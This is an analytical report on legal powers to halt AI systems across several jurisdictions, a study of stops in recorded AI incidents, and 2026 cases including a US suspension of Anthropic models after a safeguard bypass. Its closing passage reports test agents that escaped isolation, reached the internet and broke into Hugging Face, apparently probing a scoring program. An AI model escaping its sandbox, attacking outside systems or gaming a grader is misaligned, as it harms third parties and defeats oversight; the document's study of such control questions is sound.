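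To measure how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez used two language models to classify reports of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they identified no stop in about 80%. Stopping the system may not have been right in every case, and the reports may not be typical. When a stop was possible but did not happen, the usual obstacle for economic, social and false-information harms was a lack of legal authority or of an institution able to act. For physical harms, and for AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, it was usually a lack of technical means to stop the system. New legislation could supply the authority, but an order to halt an AI agent will achieve little without a technical way to carry it out.

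## Powers to stop AI systems written into law, 2023 to 2026

Several governments now have laws that let someone stop an AI system because of what it does, and not only because of how it handles personal data. Most of these powers require an incident or a broken rule, and few cover a danger that officials suspect but cannot yet prove.

### Suspending a system in the European Union

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act, 2024) has different rules for systems and models. A system is a product that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it, and a general-purpose model can be used in many systems. The Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, exam grading and credit decisions, and systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices.

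Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. A risk is the potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. The deployer must also inform the system's provider (the company that put it on the market) or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale.

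Suspending use under Article 26(5) requires little evidence, and the provider has no right to a hearing because the deployer is stopping only its own use. But a deployer often knows too little to notice a hidden danger. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions and that the deployer has no independent way to find risks. A hospital that relies on a system to sort emergency patients also has a reason not to look hard for dangers. Article 26(5) does not state when a deployer may resume use.

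Under Article 79, the national authority can stop a system for everyone in its country, in four steps:

1. If the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled, as a provisional measure.
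4. Other EU countries and the European Commission then have three months to object. If anyone objects, the Commission has six months to decide whether the measure was justified.

A suspected risk is enough to open an investigation, but an order under Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires a finding that the system breaks the Act. This is stricter than EU food law, where the precautionary principle allows a provisional ban while the science is uncertain.

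The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority orders it to act. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, much as the US Supreme Court required for the racehorse trainer John Barchi. In non-urgent cases, the hearing and the time for correction can take five weeks after the evaluation ends, whereas California suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect.

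The Act also draws on a general EU law on product checks, which can work faster. It requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk that nothing else can remove. They base this decision on a risk assessment, and the product need not have broken a rule. After a provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures of this kind.

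Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For example, a triage program might pass every required test and still lead tired nurses to overlook certain patients. The authority must first evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. If it finds a risk, it must require the company to remove it by a deadline the authority sets. Unlike Article 79, Article 82 does not list withdrawal, though withdrawal might be the only way to remove the risk.

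### A larger role for the AI Office

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to give the European Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as many chatbot companies do.

A national authority that suspects that one of these systems is dangerous has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office can take up to four months to say whether it will. In the United States, an emergency pesticide suspension expires sooner than that unless the EPA moves to cancel the registration. The AI Office can avoid the delay by acting without a request, but four months is too long to wait for a reply to an urgent warning.

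Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and offer access to its file, except for confidential and internal documents. If the company then ignores an order, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

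### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, when the provider's documents have not settled the question. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

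Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The article sets no separate standard of evidence for withdrawing a model. A provider could argue that a drastic measure cannot need less evidence than a mild one, while the Commission could argue that it needs only to judge withdrawal necessary. The provider's argument is stronger because EU measures must be proportionate, and the General Court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed their cost. The Commission would be wise to finish an evaluation before requesting a withdrawal.

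Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Model providers have the same right to be heard as system providers, with the same exception for urgent cases. The Commission can also negotiate first and make a provider's commitments binding instead of requesting measures.

The power to withdraw a model applies only to its presence on the market, so it would not stop a training run or an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A voluntary EU code of practice partly addresses this limit, since its signatories promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. These risks include loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. But each signatory decides whether its own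 model's risks are acceptable.

### When the European powers take effect

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The powers now start on different dates:

- **Deployers' duty to suspend (Article 26(5)):** 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
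- **National measures (Articles 79 and 82):** 2 August 2026.
- **Evaluation and withdrawal of models (Articles 92 and 93):** 2 August 2026, which the amendments left unchanged.

The August 2026 date has little practical effect on Article 82, because that article covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. Until December 2027, national authorities can use Article 79 mainly against systems that breach the Act's transparency rules or its bans, such as the ban on manipulating people into harming themselves.

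Older systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. A private clinic that buys such a system in 2029 might have no duty under the Act to suspend it. This spares companies from redesigning products they already sell, but suspension powers are meant for dangers that nobody suspected at the time of sale. The EU could have exempted old systems from the paperwork and still required deployers to stop using dangerous ones.

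No authority appears to have used Article 79 or 82 to take an AI system off the market, and the Commission does not appear to have asked any provider to withdraw a model. The powers are so new that this is weak evidence of how willing officials are to use them.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had a power to stop a running AI system since 2020, when it rewrote its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Under Article 60(3), the head of any central government agency may ask a company that develops, uses or provides "intelligent information technology" to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

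Under Article 60, a Korean public official can act on the prospect of future harm, before anyone is hurt or breaks a rule. The test resembles the "imminent hazard" test in US pesticide law, but Article 60 provides no hearing, time limit or conditions for resuming use. The company's only protection in the article is its right to refuse for good cause.

The power also depends on the company being able to shut the system down. The science minister may recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, but Article 60 does not let the minister require it. A company that never built one might argue that it therefore had good cause to refuse. Perez also objects that no particular agency is responsible for using the power. An official who saw a danger might reasonably expect another agency to deal with it.

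South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation has found the breach. The Act also provides for research into how emergency shutdown might work, six years after an older law gave officials the power to request it.

### Vietnam's two triggers

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, after a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency may also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he examined.

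Article 35 covers systems that were already running when the law took effect. Their operators have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state authority can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

Vietnam's Article 35 power will expire between March and September 2027, and it never covered systems launched after the law took effect. An official who suspects that a new and more capable system is dangerous has to wait for a serious incident before using Article 12. Vietnam could close this gap by making the Article 35 power permanent and extending it to new systems.

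### Suspension powers in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly address illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

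Article 24 of China's rules on human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the relevant records. This duty applies even without a breach, but the provider decides whether it has found a major threat. Under Article 30, regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend or stop the service, and can fine it up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if people's lives or health suffer.

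The duty to keep records is useful because a company that deletes its logs when it stops a chatbot may delete the evidence that would show whether the suspicion was right. Few of the other laws covered here require a company to keep its records when it stops a system.

### California's vetoed shutdown bill

California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, mainly covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

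Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use the shutdown and publish a version of its safety plan. Perez notes that the bill would have required companies renting out large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability too.

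Because shutting down a model can be dangerous, the bill required developers to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that had come to depend on the model. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so developers did not have to retrieve published weights, which would be impossible.

SB 1047 would have ensured that developers could shut down their AI systems, but each developer would have set its own conditions for doing so. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, although the state Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the law.

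Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The objection is reasonable against rules about how people use a system, since a small model can cause harm in a hospital. It is less convincing against requiring a shutdown capability, because the most capable models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed.

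### Incident reports without a power to halt

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. It requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that leads to death or injury
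- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

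Under the law, only deception counts as a critical safety incident before anyone has suffered harm. Even the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was physically hurt, might not have qualified. Companies that fail to report an incident can face civil penalties, but the law does not give the office that receives the reports the power to stop a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of deception and also gives no power to stop a model. Developers will report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

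Two arguments support keeping incident reports separate from the power to stop AI systems. If every report could lead to a halt, developers might define incidents narrowly, just as many US pilots avoid doctors for fear of losing their medical certificates. The states also need to build expertise before they can judge a frontier model. But the 24-hour deadline is of little use if an official who receives a credible report of imminent danger can only forward it. A state could protect candid reporting by promising not to punish developers for what they report promptly, while keeping a separate power to suspend.

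### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined laws and other instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and from international bodies. He included technical standards and the safety policies of AI companies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit certain outputs, such as deepfakes.

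Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible:

- the EU AI Act
- South Korea's two framework acts
- Vietnam's AI law
- China's 2023 rules on generative AI and its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots
- California's AI Transparency Act

The California act is a marginal case. If a company licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that company's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Perez finds that only the AI Act, South Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system while it is operating.

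The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding stop requirements are. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. They require operators to disclose that users are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Counting these thirteen as one instrument would reduce the total to 28 and raise the share with a binding stop requirement from 17.5% to 25%.

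The selection also leaves out the laws that authorities have actually used, such as data protection law against ChatGPT and vehicle rules against Cruise.

Perez also finds that only two triggers for a stop are based on risk and do not depend on the regulated company's judgement. South Korea's is imminent harm to life or body, and the one in Vietnam's temporary rule is a finding of serious harm by the state. The others require an incident or a breach, or let the company decide whether the trigger has been met.

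This count is arguably too low. Perez classes Article 82 of the AI Act as a compliance trigger, presumably because the authority has to evaluate compliance first. But Article 82 applies when the authority itself finds that a system is dangerous even though it complies. The Commission can also act against a model after its own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. Both European powers require a longer inquiry than South Korea's, so Perez is right that officials have very few ways to act quickly on a suspected risk.

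Perez's survey also shows that the laws treat an AI system as if it ran in one place. An AI agent may use a model on one company's servers while the program directing the model runs on another's. If the first company stops the model, the agent's earlier instructions may still take effect. If the second company shuts down the program, someone can start it again elsewhere. The AI Act requires companies to notify each other of problems, but nobody has to confirm that the whole system has stopped. Perez proposes duties to fill this gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let officials order several kinds of stop.

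### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez's other study, in which he found no stop in about 80% of cases, used incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near-harms. The database's May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents since 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

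Of the 1,213 systems, 241 were interrupted. Companies stopped their own systems in 76 cases, officials acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs stopped the other 32. Officials and courts together stopped about 8% of all the systems.

Perez counted a case as "no stop" if the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete, so the label does not always mean that someone failed to act. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, which may have prevented another collision, but the case counts as no stop. The collision lasted a few seconds, too short a time for any official to issue an order.

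The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop would have been feasible in 60%. Models will often agree by chance when most cases have the same answer, so Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, respectively.

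The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63%, which gives a moderate kappa of 0.46. Two models can also make the same mistake. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed the classification in five.

Despite this, the 80% figure is robust. Where the models disagreed and no other rule settled it, Perez assumed a stop had occurred. The opposite assumption would raise the share without a stop to 86%. Among the 677 incidents that the models classified identically throughout, that share was 83%.

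His finding about why stops did not happen is less secure. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, he judged that someone could have used an existing means of stopping in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. He classed the missing element as legal authority in 506 cases (80%) and technology in 126. But he had instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited that instruction in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those cases as technical gaps would lower the legal share to 41%.

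The biggest limitation is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents, and people rarely report a problem that someone stopped in time. Suppose 1,000 AI systems malfunction and people stop 700 of them early. If the public heard about 5% of the stopped cases and half of the rest, a database would contain 35 systems that were stopped and 150 that kept going. It would show no stop in 81% of incidents, even though people had stopped 70% of the malfunctioning systems.

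These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The study is good evidence that publicly reported AI harms are usually not stopped partway, but it cannot show what share of dangerous systems escape control. Governments could learn more by requiring companies to report near misses and successful stops as well as harms. Aviation authorities require such reports for some near misses.

### Suspected risk, past incident or broken rule

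| Trigger | Law | Who decides | Evidence needed | What can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspected risk** | EU AI Act, Article 26(5), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | The deployer's own use |
| | EU AI Act, Article 82 | National authority | Finding of risk after an evaluation, even if the system complies | The system, if nothing milder removes the risk |
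| | EU AI Act, Article 93 (also covers breaches) | European Commission | Withdrawal "necessary and appropriate"; in practice, probably serious concern after an evaluation | The model's availability on the market |
| | South Korea, informatization act, Article 60(3) | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| | Vietnam, Article 35, until 2027 | State authority | Its own finding that serious harm is a risk | Systems that predate the law |
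| | China, 2026 rules, Article 24 | Provider | Discovery of a major security threat | The service or some functions |
| **Past incident** | Vietnam, Article 12 | Company or state agency | A serious incident | The system |
| | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No one | A critical safety incident | Nothing; the developer must only report |
| **Breach of a rule** | EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | Finding that the system breaks the Act | The system on the national market |
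| | South Korea, AI act, Article 40(3) | Science minister | Breach found by an investigation | The conduct that breaks the Act |
| | China, 2023 rules, Article 21, and 2026 rules, Article 30 | Regulators | A breach that is serious or that the provider refuses to correct | The service |
| | California AI Transparency Act | Provider; courts can enforce | Removal of the system's ability to label its output | One licensee's use |

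## Frontier models halted in 2026, by government order and by their developers

The US government had no AI law that let it stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it used export control. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work that year after models broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing.

### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation and passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry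 to a weaker model.

A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relayed the stronger claim that the government had tested and approved Fable 5. Anthropic did not need approval. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June relied on voluntary cooperation and, as Perez notes, expressly stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

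On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The 90 minutes ended almost three hours before any written order existed, so this was not a legal deadline.

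Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

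If officials did talk to Anthropic for hours, the company had some chance to answer before the order, as John Barchi had when he gave racing investigators his side. But Barchi knew that his horse had failed a drug test, while Anthropic's source said that the company did not know what the threat was.

### Why a bar on foreigners shut out everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the law firm Steptoe, this is why the order depended on nationality. It covered an engineer in California with a foreign passport and no permanent residence just as it covered a customer abroad, and it also covered many of Anthropic's employees.

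The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Any American-only service would have let in some foreigners and exposed the company to penalties, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

A narrower order might have worked. Anthropic already diverted cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so Lutnick could have told it to tighten that filter and leave the rest of Fable 5 available. But someone had just found a way past the filter, and nobody yet knew whether a tighter one could also be bypassed. A full halt was safer for the first few days, but it became harder to justify as time passed.

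### What the government disclosed, and how Anthropic answered

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, and his department declined to comment. Nearly everything known about the government's thinking comes from Anthropic or from officials who spoke anonymously. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one possible bypass.

The company made four objections:

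- The bypass was narrow and revealed only minor software weaknesses that other public models could also find.
- Testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that defeated its safeguards generally.
- Nobody had shown the company a bypass that had led to harm.
- No developer can make a model completely resistant to such methods, so the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

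Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. A bill to create such a power, the AI Kill Switch Act, reached Congress the next month.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested its first objection and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. If so, the order prevented very little harm of the kind Amazon had reported, because an attacker could have used another model. Under the break-even rule, only the extra harm from leaving Fable 5 online should count.

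These tests came from the company with the most to gain from the result, and the government has not published any of its own. Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic, though. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

### The case for acting first

On 12 June, officials knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at cyberattacks, that only its safeguards kept this ability from the public, and that someone had got past them. They did not have two weeks of test results, and they would need an investigation to find out whether the gap in the safeguards was narrow. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes one export lawyer's reading, in which the cautious course was to stop access first and settle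 the technical merits later. American courts have accepted the same reasoning for suspect food since 1908.

An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat because they were not at Mythos's level. This partly answers Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5. The first bypass may have revealed only abilities that GPT-5.5 also had, but the next one might reveal abilities that only Mythos had. Another source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. At least one Democrat, Senator Mark Kelly, said he agreed with the administration.

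These are good reasons for a stop of several days, but they do not justify withholding the basis for the order from the company that had to fix the fault. The FDA explains its clinical holds to the sponsor, and Lutnick could have explained his order to Anthropic in confidence without telling attackers anything. He could also have set an expiry date, after which the department would have had to give fresh evidence to renew the order.

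### An uncertain use of export law

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used the second power to restrict every foreign national, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this.

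It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department did not already have that power.

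According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government would probably reply that a rival could train a copy of the model on its answers to an enormous number of questions, a process called distillation. But the same export rules let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers an export if the possibility of reconstruction does not make a finished program one.

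An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have ended the dispute before a judge could decide it. The government's appeal over the first drilling moratorium ended that way. The export statute also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on licences and judicial review. A developer in Anthropic's position therefore has less protection than the maker of a suspended pesticide.

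### The return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that by then more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding that the government reverse the order.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his letter. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards. The difference in treatment is understandable, because the government could name every organisation using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

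The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Some organisations that had expected to use Mythos 5 were still waiting for access.

The main change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help. It blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless requests from programmers. The company said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, more information about bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

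Perez points out that existing AI laws almost entirely neglect a staged return based on evidence. But the terms came out of private negotiations, and the government never published its requirements. Another developer in the same position would not know whether fixing one fault would be enough or whether it also had to offer the government a research partnership.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could obtain the method. A government could use the same four measures to define a trigger for suspension. The government should set the threshold itself, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models that could be suspended.

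The order also affected Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it made the model generally available about two weeks later. Perez notes that this delay rested on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest. But Anthropic's models had been offline for the previous two weeks, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

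### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute when the June order came. The company had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

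On 27 February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

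This had no end date and did not depend on an investigation, so it was not a suspension. Anthropic could probably have ended it only by accepting the department's terms. The rulings that followed are still the best available guide to how American judges treat a government that acts first against an AI company.

Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the company had received no notice or opportunity to respond, which probably violated due process. The department had also ignored safeguards that Congress required, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures.

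In August Lin ruled for Anthropic again. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's evidence "slim". She found that the statute did not cover a company openly enforcing limits in its contract, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements.

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the court refused to block the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the possible loss to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want to manage the department's technology during a war.

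On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest it. The majority also accepted that the matter was urgent, since war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Hegseth had allowed 180 days to remove the products, which fits poorly with a claim that there was no time to give notice, although stopping new uses may have been more urgent than removing old ones.

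The majority considered any procedural failings harmless because hearing from Anthropic earlier would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This would be a dangerous general rule, because an official who has already made up his mind could always say that a hearing would have made no difference. The majority's reasoning is easier to accept here because both sides agreed on the main fact, that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

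But they did not agree on everything. The government had also claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the department's version of Claude after delivering it, and later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A short exchange of letters before the decision might have corrected the mistake.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress wrote the statute to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly limiting its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

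Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the June order would be harder to defend than the designation. The court excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because Anthropic soon received reasons it could contest, and Lutnick's letter contained no reasons. The earlier dispute also made written reasons more important in June, because a company that has just persuaded a judge that the government was probably retaliating against it will suspect the next order, even if that order is sound.

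### A plan to pause together and a promise withdrawn

For years, developers had discussed halting their own work. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. The developers then study the danger and put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

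A hypothetical example shows why developers might need to pause together. Suppose a pause would save each of two developers $400 million in expected accident costs but cost each $200 million in delay. If both pause, each is $200 million better off. If only one pauses, it also loses $400 million of business to its rival, leaving it $200 million worse off and the rival $400 million better off. Each developer therefore does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to none.

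Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and law. In the example, a developer would pause only if public pressure cost it more than $200 million. An agreement or a law could impose a penalty of that size. But agreements between competitors to hold back products can break competition law, so developers might need government permission even for a voluntary scheme.

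Anthropic made its own promise in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company dropped that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes commercial sense, and a lone pause may do little for the public if a rival soon builds the same thing. But the new policy is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when developers are most likely to take risks.

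### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's August halts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the internet, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. According to Perez, who cites an outside investigation, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand the automated program that scored the test. Hugging Face ended the break-in but did not know who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

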